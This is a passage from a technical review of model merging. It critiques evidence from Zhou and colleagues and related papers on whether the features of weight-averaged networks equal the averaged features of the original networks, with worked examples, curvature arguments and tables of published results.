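| Copy of the nearer endpoint: "1 minus the cosine" as a share of the baseline's | about 1/4 | about 1/16 |
| Unrelated random pre-activations, after a ReLU: normalised gap | 26% | 18% |
| Unrelated random pre-activations, after a ReLU: cosine | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated random pre-activations, after a ReLU: coefficient | 0.81 | 0.89 |

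The second row assumes endpoint features of equal length with a small angle between them.

The spread across inputs matters as much as the average. Zhou and colleagues showed standard deviations in 2023 and the lower and upper quartiles in 2024. A sizeable group of failures can be invisible in the quartiles. If the normalised gap is 3% for 80% of the inputs and 50% for the other 20%, both quartiles are 3%. Adding the 95th percentile would show the second group.

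Averaging signed errors is riskier because they can cancel. The "Projection Distance" in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity* averages the coefficient over all inputs before measuring how far the result is from 1. If the coefficient were 0.5 on half of the inputs and 1.5 on the other half, the score would be zero, the same as if the coefficient were 1 on every input.

The normalised gap becomes unstable when A and B have almost the same features. Suppose the gap's length is 0.05 on each of ten inputs, and the endpoint distance is 1 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth. The tenth input then has a normalised gap of 500% and raises the mean to 54.5%. The median is 5%, and dividing the total gap by the total distance gives 5.5%. Either is a better summary than the mean, as long as it is reported with the number of inputs that had nearly identical endpoint features.

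No cut-off follows from the mathematics, but a reasonable standard at the midpoint is a median normalised gap below 10% and a 95th percentile below 26%, in every layer and on both tasks. At α = ¼, where a copy scores only 25%, the limits should be about half as large. In a residual network, both the residual stream and the output of each block have to meet the standard.

If the cosine is close to 1 but the coefficient is well below 1, the features agree only in direction. This supports layerwise linear feature connectivity only if the directions agree much more closely than a copy's would, and it does not support cross-task linearity. The control pair should fail clearly.

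## What published comparisons found

Zhou and colleagues reported the finding in 2023 for networks trained on one task, and extended it in a second paper in 2024 to networks fine-tuned on different tasks. Both papers plot their cosines and coefficients but don't tabulate them, which limits what a reader can conclude.

At the midpoint, the plotted "1 minus the cosine" would be about a quarter of the baseline's if the features were copied from an endpoint, and about a tenth after a ReLU if the pre-activations were random and unrelated. A normalised gap of 10% corresponds to 1% of the baseline, and a gap of about 20% corresponds to 4%. On a printed plot, 1% and 4% both look like zero, so such plots can rule out copying but can't show whether the gap is 10% or less.

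### Networks trained on one task

The 2023 experiments used copies of the same network that were then trained separately. The fully connected networks on MNIST shared only their random starting weights and trained separately for all 30 passes through the data. The convolutional classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on a reduced version of ImageNet) shared a few passes of training before the copies were split.

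Zhou and colleagues also trained networks independently and then reordered the units of one to match the other. This worked for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20 they followed an earlier method, making the network 32 times as wide and replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation. They left out VGG-16 because reordering did not make its copies linearly mode connected. The result for reordered networks therefore covers only architectures in which averaging the weights after reordering kept the error low.

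In both groups, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between merged and averaged features was close to zero in nearly every layer at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while the baseline was not. The coefficients were close to 1 in most cases. The control, independently trained networks without reordering, had a far larger cosine distance at the midpoint.

The comparison with the baseline is evidence against copying as an explanation, and the control and the coefficients are evidence against chance. The size of the normalised gap is still unknown, and in the residual networks the residual stream could score well even if a late block failed.

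The paper tabulates the results of one related test. The researchers ran an image through the early layers of A, passed the resulting features to the later layers of B, and counted the wrong answers. They tested only split copies, at every possible switching point.

| Network | Error of A | Error of B | Lowest error after switching | Highest error after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.90% | 1.77% | 1.92% (after the third hidden layer) | 2.69% (after the first) |
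| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87% | 7.10% | 6.88% (near the end) | 11.84% (after the fifth of 13 convolutional layers) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.69% | 8.58% | 8.99% (after the last block) | 13.35% (after the third of nine blocks) |

Zhou and colleagues describe these error rates as close to those of the original networks. That is accurate for the last layers but overstated for some earlier ones. With the switch after its fifth convolutional layer, VGG-16 made about two-thirds more mistakes than the worse of the two originals. Still, random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be wrong 90% of the time, so B's later layers could use most of what A's earlier layers had computed. The tables don't include independently trained networks, so they don't show how much of this depends on the shared start.

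The test provides little evidence about averaging, because it doesn't involve a merged network. It also shows that accuracy is a poor way to detect copying when both endpoints have the same task. If B's last layers work as well with A's features as with B's own, they would work equally well with the features of a merged network that had copied A.

### Networks fine-tuned on different tasks

In the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues pretrained a small fully connected network on upright handwritten digits for one pass through the data. They then fine-tuned four copies for one pass each on digits rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, respectively. They also pretrained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-100 classes for ten passes, and fine-tuned four copies for ten passes each on four other sets of five classes. Each experiment therefore had six pairs of fine-tuned copies, with each copy in three pairs.

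They tested every pair on the held-out images of both tasks, which came to 20,000 images for each pair of digit networks. The paper gives the same figure for the CIFAR-100 pairs, but that must be a mistake, because the CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images per class, so ten classes have only 1,000.

The results followed the same pattern as in 2023. At all three values of α, 1 minus the cosine was close to zero for the merged features and clearly above zero for the baseline. The coefficients clustered around 1, which matters more here because cross-task linearity allows no scaling factor. The quartiles were close together, so at least the middle half of the images behaved alike.

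As before, copying is an unlikely explanation given the comparison with the baseline, and chance is unlikely given the coefficients. But the 2024 comparison lacks the independently trained pairs that served as a control in 2023. The closest substitute is a ResNet-18 run without pretraining, from a larger experiment on pretraining length. Like the 2023 comparison, the 2024 one does not report a normalised gap. Its tasks were also easy, since a rotated digit has the same strokes as an upright one.

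### Averaging several fine-tunes

Engineers often fine-tune one network several times on the same task with different settings, such as the learning rate, and average the resulting weights. Zhou and colleagues took 20 image transformers that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and formed all 1,140 possible groups of three. For each group, they measured the accuracy of the network with averaged weights and the accuracy of an ensemble that averaged the three networks' scores, both on 10,000 test images. The two accuracies were positively correlated across the groups.

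This correlation is weak evidence that the merged scores equal the averaged scores. Each network belongs to 171 of the groups, so the 1,140 points are far from independent. A group of accurate networks is also likely to give both an accurate merged network and an accurate ensemble, even if the two disagree about individual images. If the merged network and the ensemble each mislabelled 20% of the images, the plot would look the same whether they mislabelled the same images or entirely different ones.

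The paper's comparison of features is better evidence. It drew on five networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and ten fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its baseline was the average "1 minus the cosine" between the merged features and each network's own features. When all the features have similar lengths and the angles are small, the merged score divided by this baseline is

g² / (g² + r²),

where g is the length of the gap and r is the typical distance of the individual networks' features from their average. A merged network that copied a typical member would have g = r and a ratio of one half, however many networks went into the average. The published scores were close to zero beside the baseline, so the merged features were much nearer to the average than the individual networks' features were. This baseline is also easier to read off a plot. For two networks, a normalised gap of 10% corresponds to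 a ratio of about 4%, instead of the 1% that the other baseline requires.

In a later comparison, *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) looked at the individual decisions of a text model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several described options. They fine-tuned four copies on the same data with different random seeds and merged them in pairs. Two copies differed on 9.5% of 1,065 test decisions, and a merged model differed from each of the two copies it was made from on 5.2%.

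If both figures are averages over the same pairs, they limit how often the merged network disagreed with both seeds when the seeds agreed. Wherever two seeds give different answers, the merged network must disagree with at least one of them, which already accounts for an average disagreement of 4.75%. The remaining 0.45 percentage points mean that it differed from two agreeing seeds on at most 0.45% of decisions, or about five of the 1,065. Output averaging would produce this pattern, because averaged scores seldom give a different answer from two networks that agree. Copying one seed would also produce it, with an average disagreement of exactly 4.75%.

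The same researchers fine-tuned specialists, each with an extra skill such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. Averaging the weights of four specialists kept 52% of their gains over the ordinary fine-tune. If the merged model's scores matched the average of the specialists' scores, an ensemble that averaged those scores would also keep 52%. Khan and colleagues built six ensembles, combining the predictions in three ways, and these kept between 26% and 54% of the gains. Of the three ways, only picking the most confident specialist did as well as averaging the weights.

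That is weak evidence against exact output averaging. The interval around the 52% runs from 38% to 64%, and retraining one specialist with another seed changed the result by up to eight points. An ensemble that averages probabilities can also choose a different option from one that averages scores. The test questions were synthetic and labeled by a language model, and every network came from the same base model. The experiment measured only decisions, so it doesn't show what happened in the hidden layers.

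In another result from the same paper, the merged network halfway between the ordinary fine-tune and a specialist kept 83% of one skill, 77% and 75% of two others, and only 33% of a fourth. An answer changes only when one score overtakes another, so accuracy can jump or lag even if every score changes at a constant rate. The uneven figures therefore don't show that the features moved unevenly, and measuring how much of a skill survives can't replace measuring the features.

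### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Adding a share λ of two task vectors to the pretrained weights gives the midpoint of two networks with doubled shares, as explained earlier. Zhou and colleagues used this to translate the addition into an operation on features. If features average, then

f(θ₀ + λτ_A + λτ_B; x) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ_A; x) + ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ_B; x).

On this reading, the network with both task vectors can do both tasks because its features are a blend of the two networks' features.

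The researchers tested the equation on two sizes of image transformer, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, each fine-tuned separately on eight datasets that included cars, textures, satellite images and traffic signs. They also tested T5, a text model whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the answer, fine-tuned separately on six datasets that ranged from film reviews to news summaries. They compared every pair of fine-tuned models of the same type and size, which gave 28 pairs for each image transformer and 15 for T5. They used 10,000 test images per image transformer pair and 1,000 test texts per T5 pair. For T5's decoder, they recorded the features when it was about to write its first word.

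The cosines and coefficients again supported the equation at λ = 0.4, but the paper is unclear about which networks it compared. The endpoints in the equation have shares of 0.8, but the plots label them 0.4, which would mean the merged network had 0.2 of each vector. If the labels are right, the endpoints were half as far apart as those for the λ = 0.4 merge. A smooth gap would then be about a quarter as long, and the normalised gap about half as large.

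Subtracting a task vector makes a network worse at that task, often with little effect on its other abilities. Here the pretrained network itself is the midpoint, between a network with the task vector added and one with it subtracted:

f(θ₀; x) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + λτ; x) + ½f(θ₀ − λτ; x).

Rearranging this gives

f(θ₀ − λτ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) − [f(θ₀ + λτ; x) − f(θ₀; x)].

The term in square brackets is the change in the features when the vector is added. Subtracting the vector from the weights should therefore remove from the features what adding it would put in. Zhou and colleagues tested the first form of the equation on the same models, again at 0.4, using each task's own test data. They found cosines close to 1 relative to the baseline, and coefficients close to 1.

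The second form needs a smaller gap than the first to be accurate. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1 after pretraining, and a scaled task vector adds 0.2 to each. For an input of 1, the unit's value is 1.44 with the vector added, 1 in the pretrained network and 0.64 with the vector subtracted. The average of 1.44 and 0.64 is 1.04, so the gap is 0.04 and the normalised gap is 5%. But the rearranged equation predicts 0.56 for the network with the vector subtracted. This is off by 0.08, which is 22% of the actual change of 0.36.

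The rearrangement doubles the gap, and the change to be predicted is only about half the distance between the endpoints, so the relative error is about four times the normalised gap. A normalised gap of 10%, which would count as good agreement in most comparisons, would make the predicted effect of subtraction wrong by about 40%. A cosine score that merely looks like zero on a plot is therefore not enough to show that subtracting weights subtracts features accurately.

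### Inserting features into the pretrained network

A further set of tests asked whether averaged features work, regardless of how similar they look to anything else. For the addition of task vectors, the procedure had four steps:

1. Run an image through a network with a share λ of task A's vector, and record the features after Block 9, three-quarters of the way through ViT-B/32.
2. Do the same with task B's vector.
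3. Average the two sets of features.
4. Put the average in place of the pretrained network's own features after Block 9, run the remaining pretrained blocks, and check the answer.

Zhou and colleagues did this on both tasks for values of λ from 0.05 to 1, with 2,000 test images. The pretrained network performed well on both tasks when it received the averaged features. When it received only A's or only B's features, it could do only the corresponding task.

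This is stronger evidence than a cosine because the later blocks respond to the parts of the features that affect the answer, however small those parts are. Suppose the features are (100, 1, 0) in A and (100, 0, 1) in B, and a later unit recognises A's task only if the second entry is above 0.25. The average, (100, ½, ½), meets this condition. A copy of B's features does not, and accuracy on A's task would reveal this failure even though the copy's cosine with the average is above 0.9999.

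Using different tasks also removes the weakness of the 2023 switching test, in which one network's features could stand in for the other's. With different tasks, a copy of either endpoint would fail on one of the two.

The addition test shows that the average would be useful if the merged network produced it. The test never runs the merged network, so it does not show that the network's features equal the average. The evidence for that still comes from the cosines and coefficients. A direct test would be to insert the merged network's features after the same block and compare the answers image by image.

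The researchers came closer to this with subtraction. In ViT-L/14, they replaced the pretrained features after Block 19 with either the features predicted by the rearranged equation, which subtracts the feature change from the pretrained features, or the actual features of the network with the task vector subtracted. With the predicted features, accuracy fell sharply on the task as λ increased but stayed nearly constant on the pretraining task. The actual features gave similar results on both tasks.

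Of the 2024 results, this one comes closest to checking both sides of an averaging equation by their effects. But it compares accuracy over a whole test set, so the two replacements could still differ on individual images. Accuracy also misses any error too small to change the top-scoring label. Agreement is even easier to reach on a task the network is supposed to forget, since two sets of features can both give wrong answers for different reasons. The nearly constant accuracy on the pretraining task is more informative, because the features had to remain usable for that task.

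The paper shows these insertion results for selected tasks and one block in each model. An average that works after Block 9 might not work after Block 3, where many more pretrained layers would have to process it.

### Large language models

The 2024 paper left a thorough test on large language models to later work. Its appendix lists Llama-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, among the architectures for the addition test, but its plots show results only for the image transformers and T5.

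*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on school mathematics, coding, and translation between Chinese and English. It measured how evenly the features changed as the weights moved in a straight line from their pretrained to their fine-tuned values. For nearly all the models, the features of the whole network were clearly nonlinear in the weights. The features of single layers, attention modules and feed-forward modules were close to linear.

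To score a module, the researchers gave it the pretrained network's features as input at every point on the line. This removes accumulated errors from earlier layers and the cross term between the module's weights and its changing input. With the input fixed, a module made of a single matrix would have to be perfectly linear in its weights. Real modules contain several matrices and an activation function, so their near-linearity is an empirical finding. In a merged network, however, each module receives altered inputs, and only the whole-network score includes the effects of those changes.

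The whole-network result seems to conflict with the results for image transformers and T5. Different scoring methods may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues compared entire feature vectors, whereas the Llama-2 study compared changes from the pretrained features, which removes the large component that all the networks share.

The Llama-2 study also tested harder merges, using every combination of the shares 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for two task vectors. In 15 of these 25 combinations the shares add up to more than 1, which puts the merged network and the pretrained weights on opposite sides of the line between the two fine-tunes. For three task vectors, the shares add up to more than 1 in 26 of the 27 combinations. Cross-task linearity doesn't cover such points. This can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the test of single fine-tuned models also found nonlinearity,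 and it used only weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones.

The paper shows its linearity scores in plots and the merged models' performance in a table. The table's "separate models" column gives the average score of the individual fine-tunes on their own tasks.

| Model and tasks | Separate models | Plain weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics and coding | 32.35 | 25.14 |
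| Llama-2-7B, mathematics and translation | 62.62 | 53.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, coding and translation | 50.99 | 49.25 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics and coding | 34.02 | 33.57 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics and translation | 65.16 | 64.57 |
| Llama-2-13B, coding and translation | 51.26 | 52.28 |

Averaging two sets of weights barely lowered the larger model's performance, while the smaller model lost between two and nine points. The larger model's features as a whole were still nonlinear in the weights, so good performance after a merge is not evidence that the merged model's features are the average of the original models' features.

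The researchers also used linearity to choose the merging shares. They derived a formula that gives the best share for each task if features change linearly. For mathematics and translation on Llama-2-13B, the merged model scored 18.90 when they applied the formula to the whole network and 66.08 when they applied it to each layer separately. This fits the claim that layers are more linear than the network. But near-linearity did not guarantee a good merge. Single attention heads had good linearity scores, yet applying the formula to them gave an average of only 30.17, with large swings between runs. The researchers suggest that heads take on different roles during fine-tuning, so one head cannot replace several.

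In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers problems such as mathematics questions and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters through this training in 13 settings. They fitted a straight line to each weight as a function of the training step and recorded R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for.

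In the main run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, with most values near 0.8. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave R² values around 0.4. The researchers also tracked the log-probability each checkpoint assigned to every token in a fixed set of texts. These log-probabilities also had an R² near 0.8. The typical R² for both weights and tokens stayed above 0.7 in all 13 settings.

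Because the texts are fixed, this study treats the network as a function of its weights. If the weights moved in an exactly straight line, the checkpoints between the first and the last would be merges of those two. If the outputs also changed at a constant rate, they would satisfy output averaging.

An R² of 0.7 is too loose a standard to establish this, however. A quantity that grows as the fourth power of the training step has an R² of 0.75, yet halfway through training it has covered only a sixteenth of its path, a normalised gap of 44%. Random fluctuation around a straight path could produce the same R², so R² alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

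One measurement in the paper bears more directly on averaging. If a layer's weights and its input both change steadily, its pre-activations after t steps are

(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔWx₀ + W₀Δx) + t²ΔWΔx.

The last term is the difference in weights times the difference in incoming features, the same product that appears in the cross term between two merged networks. At the midpoint of the run, the gap would be a quarter of this term's final size, so if the term made up 10% of the total change, the layer's pre-activations would have a normalised gap of 2.5%. Wang and colleagues found the term negligible beside the others in a representative layer, where most of the change came from the altered input. Their result covers the linear step in one layer, so it leaves out activation functions and errors carried over from earlier layers.

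In the same paper, the researchers extrapolated from two checkpoints by extending either the line through their weights or the line through their output scores. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, the model with extrapolated weights did best on a set of competition mathematics problems at about step 900 and got worse beyond it. Comparing the two methods would test linearity more strictly. If the scores were exactly linear in the weights, both methods would give the same scores on a fixed text at every distance, so any difference would directly measure the nonlinearity.

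These results are compatible with those for Llama-2 because they involve different kinds of endpoint. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single run of reinforcement learning, which typically uses a learning rate of about one millionth. The Llama-2 fine-tunes came from supervised training at twenty times that rate, so their weights may have moved much further. Distance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the typical R² in the reinforcement-learning runs stayed above 0.7 even with a tenfold increase in the learning rate. Scoring both kinds of endpoint with the normalised gap would show how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the measures.

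## What makes the features average

The comparisons don't explain why two trained networks satisfy so many equations at once. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. Their 2023 paper follows an input through the layers and gives two conditions under which no layer introduces an error. Their 2024 paper treats a feature as a smooth function of all the weights together and bounds how much it can curve between the endpoints.

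### Two conditions on every layer

The hand-worked network had two sources of error, switching units and the cross term. The 2023 theorem of Zhou and colleagues excludes both by assumption. For a given set of inputs, it requires two things of every layer:

- **Weak additivity:** no unit has a positive pre-activation in one endpoint and a negative one in the other, so the ReLU averages exactly.
- **Commutativity:** (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0, where h_A and h_B are the features that enter the layer.

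If both conditions hold, the merged features equal the averaged features at every layer and for every α. The proof is by induction on the layers.

At the input, layer 0, all three networks receive the same x, so the claim holds because αx + (1−α)x = x. If the claim holds at layer ℓ−1, then layer ℓ of the merged network receives αh_A + (1−α)h_B. Its pre-activations differ from the averaged ones only by the cross term −α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B), which is zero by commutativity. The pre-activations therefore average exactly, and by weak additivity so do the features after the ReLU. By induction, the claim holds at every layer up to the output, which has no ReLU and so needs only commutativity.

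The first layer satisfies commutativity automatically, because h_A − h_B = x − x = 0. It still has to satisfy weak additivity.

The conditions are also close to necessary. Suppose the features below a layer average exactly. If a unit is on in one endpoint and off in the other, a cross term could cancel the switching error at one value of α but not at every value, because the two errors vary differently with α. If a unit is on in both endpoints, any cross term moves its feature away from the average. The exception is a unit that is off in both, where a cross term has no effect as long as the merged pre-activation stays below zero.

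The theorem therefore nearly restates what it is meant to explain. It shows where errors can arise, but not why training should produce networks that avoid them.

### How closely trained networks meet the conditions

Zhou and colleagues scored both conditions by dividing the squared distance between the two sides of each equation by the product of the sides' lengths. Because the distance is squared, a score of 0.01 means the two sides differ by about 10% of their length.

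The weak additivity result for each test input is the largest score over the range of α. Networks that shared a start and independently trained networks after reordering both scored close to zero, far below independently trained pairs without reordering. Unrelated random pre-activations would score about 0.16 at the midpoint, by the same calculation that gave the cosine of 0.93. A score of 0.016 would look negligible by comparison, but the error would still be about a third as long as for the random pre-activations.

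The commutativity test compared W_Ah_A + W_Bh_B with W_Ah_B + W_Bh_A. The score for the difference between these sums was negligible compared with the scores for the difference in weights and the difference in incoming features. This rules out the trivial case in which the sums match because the weights or features already coincide.

A commutativity score far below the difference scores is not evidence that the differences cancel, because a product of two small differences is always much smaller than either one. In the two-layer chain with weights of 1.2 in A and 1 in B, the weights and the incoming features each have a difference score of 0.033, and the commutativity score is only 0.0003 even though nothing cancels. It is fairer to compare the commutativity score with a quarter of the product of the two difference scores, which is also 0.0003 here.

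A better control, on ResNet-20, found far lower commutativity scores in linearly connected pairs than in independently trained pairs. But independently trained pairs also differ more in their weights and features, so the lower scores could come from cancellation or simply from the connected networks being closer together. Ignoring biases, half the square root of the score is the length of the midpoint cross term as a fraction of the length of the averaged pre-activations. For example, a score of 0.01 means the cross term is about 5% as long as the averaged pre-activations.

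### Why reordering the units helps

Commutativity explains why reordering one network's units can make averaging work. The length of a product of matrices is at most the product of their lengths, so

‖(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B)‖ ≤ ‖W_A − W_B‖ · ‖h_A − h_B‖.

Matching by weights picks the order of B's units that makes the sum of the first factor over the layers small. Matching by activations does the same for the second factor. Either method lowers the upper bound on the cross term.

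For example, in the earlier pair of two-unit networks that both compute y = x, the output weights differ by (2, −2) and the hidden features at x = 1 differ by (1, −1). The dot product of these differences is 4, so the cross term at the midpoint is −1, which cancels the correct output of 1. Swapping B's two units makes both differences zero.

Lowering the upper bound is an indirect way to reduce the product, which can be zero even when both factors are large. Searching for the order of units that minimises the product itself would be more direct, but Zhou and colleagues show that this involves quadratic assignment problems, which are NP-hard. Matching units by their activations also reduces the number that switch on or off, because units with similar features tend to be on for the same inputs.

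Zhou and colleagues suggest that a good order exists because of low rank. A low-rank weight matrix maps most directions in its input to zero, so W_A(h_A − h_B) can be zero even if the features differ. They found that both the weights and the features of trained networks were approximately low-rank.

This fits the finding that matching fails in narrow networks and in networks early in training. A narrow network has few spare directions, and the weights of a barely trained network still resemble random matrices. In a widened ResNet-20, the stable rank of the weight matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value) was much lower at the end of training than after one pass through the data.

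However, low rank does not specifically favour averaging. Ito and colleagues report that commutativity fails in the very wide networks that they merged without reordering the neurons. Each network's weights map the other's features to nearly zero, so at the midpoint the cross term removes half of the averaged pre-activations.

This pattern also depends on low rank. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the rank, the merged networks lost both the feature pattern and their accuracy. A low-rank W_A can map the difference h_A − h_B to zero, which helps the features average, or it can map h_B itself to zero, which produces the uneven mixture. Reordering probably makes the first outcome more likely because it brings h_B closer to h_A.

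### Small curvature

The curvature explanation needs no layers. Let f be one feature value for a fixed input, and let θ₀ be any reference point in the space of weights. To second order,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f · (θ − θ₀) + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f holds the slopes of f with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, holds its second derivatives. Both are taken at θ₀.

Write u = θ_A − θ₀ and v = θ_B − θ₀. The merged network is then at αu + (1−α)v from θ₀. The constant and slope terms average exactly, so they drop out of the gap. The quadratic terms leave

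½[(αu + (1−α)v)ᵀH(αu + (1−α)v) − αuᵀHu − (1−α)vᵀHv] = −(α(1−α)/2)(u − v)ᵀH(u − v).

Since u − v = θ_A − θ_B, the gap is about −α(1−α)/2 times the curvature along the line between the endpoints. A feature that curves upwards along this line is therefore smaller in the merged network than the weighted average of its values at the endpoints.

For the sum unit on the image (2, 1), the curvature term (u − v)ᵀH(u − v) is 0.24. One eighth of that is 0.03, the gap found by hand. The curvature term is also twice the 0.12 in the cross term. For two layers without switching units, the layerwise and curvature explanations describe the same error.

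Zhou and colleagues' 2024 bound replaces the curvature along the line with λ_max, the largest curvature in any direction, times the squared distance between the endpoints. In a network with millions of weights, the bound can be very loose. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in all others, and 1% of the squared distance lies in the high-curvature direction. The curvature along the line is then about 0.11 times the squared distance, while the bound uses 10 times the squared distance. So features can average well even when the network curves sharply in some directions.

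The gap can also be small when the feature bends considerably. Suppose a feature goes from 0 to 1 along the line, and its slope rises steadily from 0.6 to 1.4. Halfway along, the feature is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the normalised gap is only 10%, even though the slope more than doubles from one end to the other.

The idea behind this argument is older than the feature comparisons. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Izmailov and colleagues averaged weights from several points in one training run. They argued that the averaged network should closely match an ensemble of the individual networks, because its outputs differ from the ensemble's only to second order in the distance between the weights, whereas the individual networks' outputs differ from each other to first order. *Model Soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) makes a related second-order comparison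 for networks fine-tuned with different settings.

### Evidence for the curvature explanation

To test their bound, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of ResNet-20 networks, each fine-tuned from a common start on CIFAR-10 with different settings. They fitted a regression that predicts the midpoint gap from the bound's leading term:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Largest curvature times squared distance | 0.903 |
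| Squared distance alone | 0.839 |
| Largest curvature alone | 0.782 |

The combined term predicts best, as expected from the theorem, although distance alone does nearly as well. But this test measured the loss, not a feature, so the correlation doesn't establish that the bound predicts the gap in the features. The two can differ because, as in an earlier example, outputs can average perfectly while the squared loss dips at the midpoint.

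An intervention supports the curvature explanation more directly. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a form of fine-tuning that favours weights around which the loss changes little. For several pairs of tasks on the image transformer ViT-B/32, this brought the features closer to averaging at every layer than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the method flattens the loss and may also change how far the weights move, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the features' curvature.

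The theorem covers one scalar at a time, so each entry of a feature vector needs its own curvature. It also applies only to smooth functions, which excludes ReLU units that switch on or off between A and B. For a first-layer unit with a pre-activation of 0.4 in A and −0.2 in B, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula gives no gap, but the true gap at the midpoint is 0.1. The layerwise explanation handles this case through weak additivity.

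A shorter distance between two networks' weights lowers the upper limit that the leading term places on their features' deviation from averaging, but it does not always lower the deviation itself. The leading term therefore does not fully support a theorem in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), which states that if a fine-tuned network is closer to the pretrained weights than to another fine-tuned network, its features deviate less from averaging when it is interpolated with the pretrained weights.

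A shorter distance between two sets of weights does not always mean a smaller midpoint gap, the difference between the feature at the midpoint and the average of the features at the endpoints. Suppose the feature is the product of two weights, with the pretrained weights at (1, 1), A at (1.2, 1.2) and B at (1.2, 0.8). A is 0.28 from the pretrained weights and 0.4 from B. Yet the midpoint gap is 0.01 between A and the pretrained weights and zero between A and B, because only one weight changes between A and B.

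### Is the network simply linear near its pretrained weights?

A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the first-order formula f(θ₀) + ∇f · (θ − θ₀) is accurate. If so, features average for every pair of fine-tunes. In neural tangent kernel theory, the formula becomes exact throughout training as the network's width goes to infinity. Real networks have finite width, so whether the formula is accurate for them has to be tested empirically.

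Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested it on image transformers from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. They fine-tuned each transformer on eight tasks and applied the resulting task vectors to the linearised network, which computes the first-order formula in place of the real network. Its accuracy on single tasks was significantly lower than that of the ordinary fine-tuned networks, at every model size. They then added all eight task vectors at once, choosing the best common share for each method. The average accuracies over the eight tasks were:

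| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and merging | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| The same task vectors in the linearised network | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning and merging in linearised form | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The drop of 10 to 14 points from the second row to the third shows that merging uses the nonlinear part of the network. But linearity still helps merging. The linearised ViT-B/32 kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy after merging, while the ordinary one kept 76.5%. Merged accuracy was highest when the linearised network was trained directly, so that the task vectors suited it.

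In 2024, Zhou and colleagues replied that their finding doesn't depend on linearisation. They measured approximate averaging on the original fine-tuned networks, and their theorem keeps the second-order term that linearisation discards.

The reply is logically correct. Let e_A and e_B be the errors of the linear prediction at the two endpoints. If the features are quadratic in the weights and the two task vectors don't interact, the error at the midpoint is ¼(e_A + e_B). Subtracting the endpoints' average error, ½(e_A + e_B), gives a gap of −¼(e_A + e_B).

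Suppose also that the two feature changes have equal lengths and are at right angles, and that the same is true of the two errors. The normalised gap is then a quarter of the relative error in each linear prediction. If linearisation has a 40% error in each feature change, which could easily ruin a classifier's accuracy, the normalised gap is still only 10%. Features can therefore average well even when the linearised network is inaccurate.

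The reply works less well as a defence of the curvature explanation. Hidekel and Raviv's result suggests that task vectors do interact, because fine-tuning the network on one task left its response to another task's vector pointing in a nearly unrelated direction. Such an interaction could shrink or enlarge the gap, depending on its sign.

A second-order expansion around the pretrained weights, where Zhou and colleagues measured the curvature, may also be inaccurate for a change this large. The theorem allows any reference point, so a better test would measure the curvature of the features at points between the endpoints.

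Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different explanation for why task vectors can be added, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector changes the network's outputs only on its own task's inputs. On an image from task A, adding task B's vector should then make no difference:

f(θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B; x) = f(θ₀ + α_Aτ_A; x).

Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies disentanglement, if averaging also carries over from one pair of networks to the next. They derive that the merged output is approximately a sum of one term for each task vector and one for the pretrained network. But they don't show that a task's term vanishes on other tasks' inputs, which is the defining part of disentanglement. They call cross-task linearity a relaxed version of the property.

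Averaging and disentanglement don't imply each other. If a network is exactly linear in its weights, its outputs always average, but task B's vector could still change its outputs on task A's images. A disentangled network's outputs may not average either. Suppose B's vector doesn't change the outputs on A's images, and a score on those images grows as the square of A's share. At the midpoint, the merged network's score has made a quarter of its full change, while the average of the two networks' scores has made half.

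### The role of pretraining

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found disentanglement in pretrained networks but not in randomly initialised ones. Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar dependence in the averaging of features, and varied four things:

| What changed | Networks and data | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|
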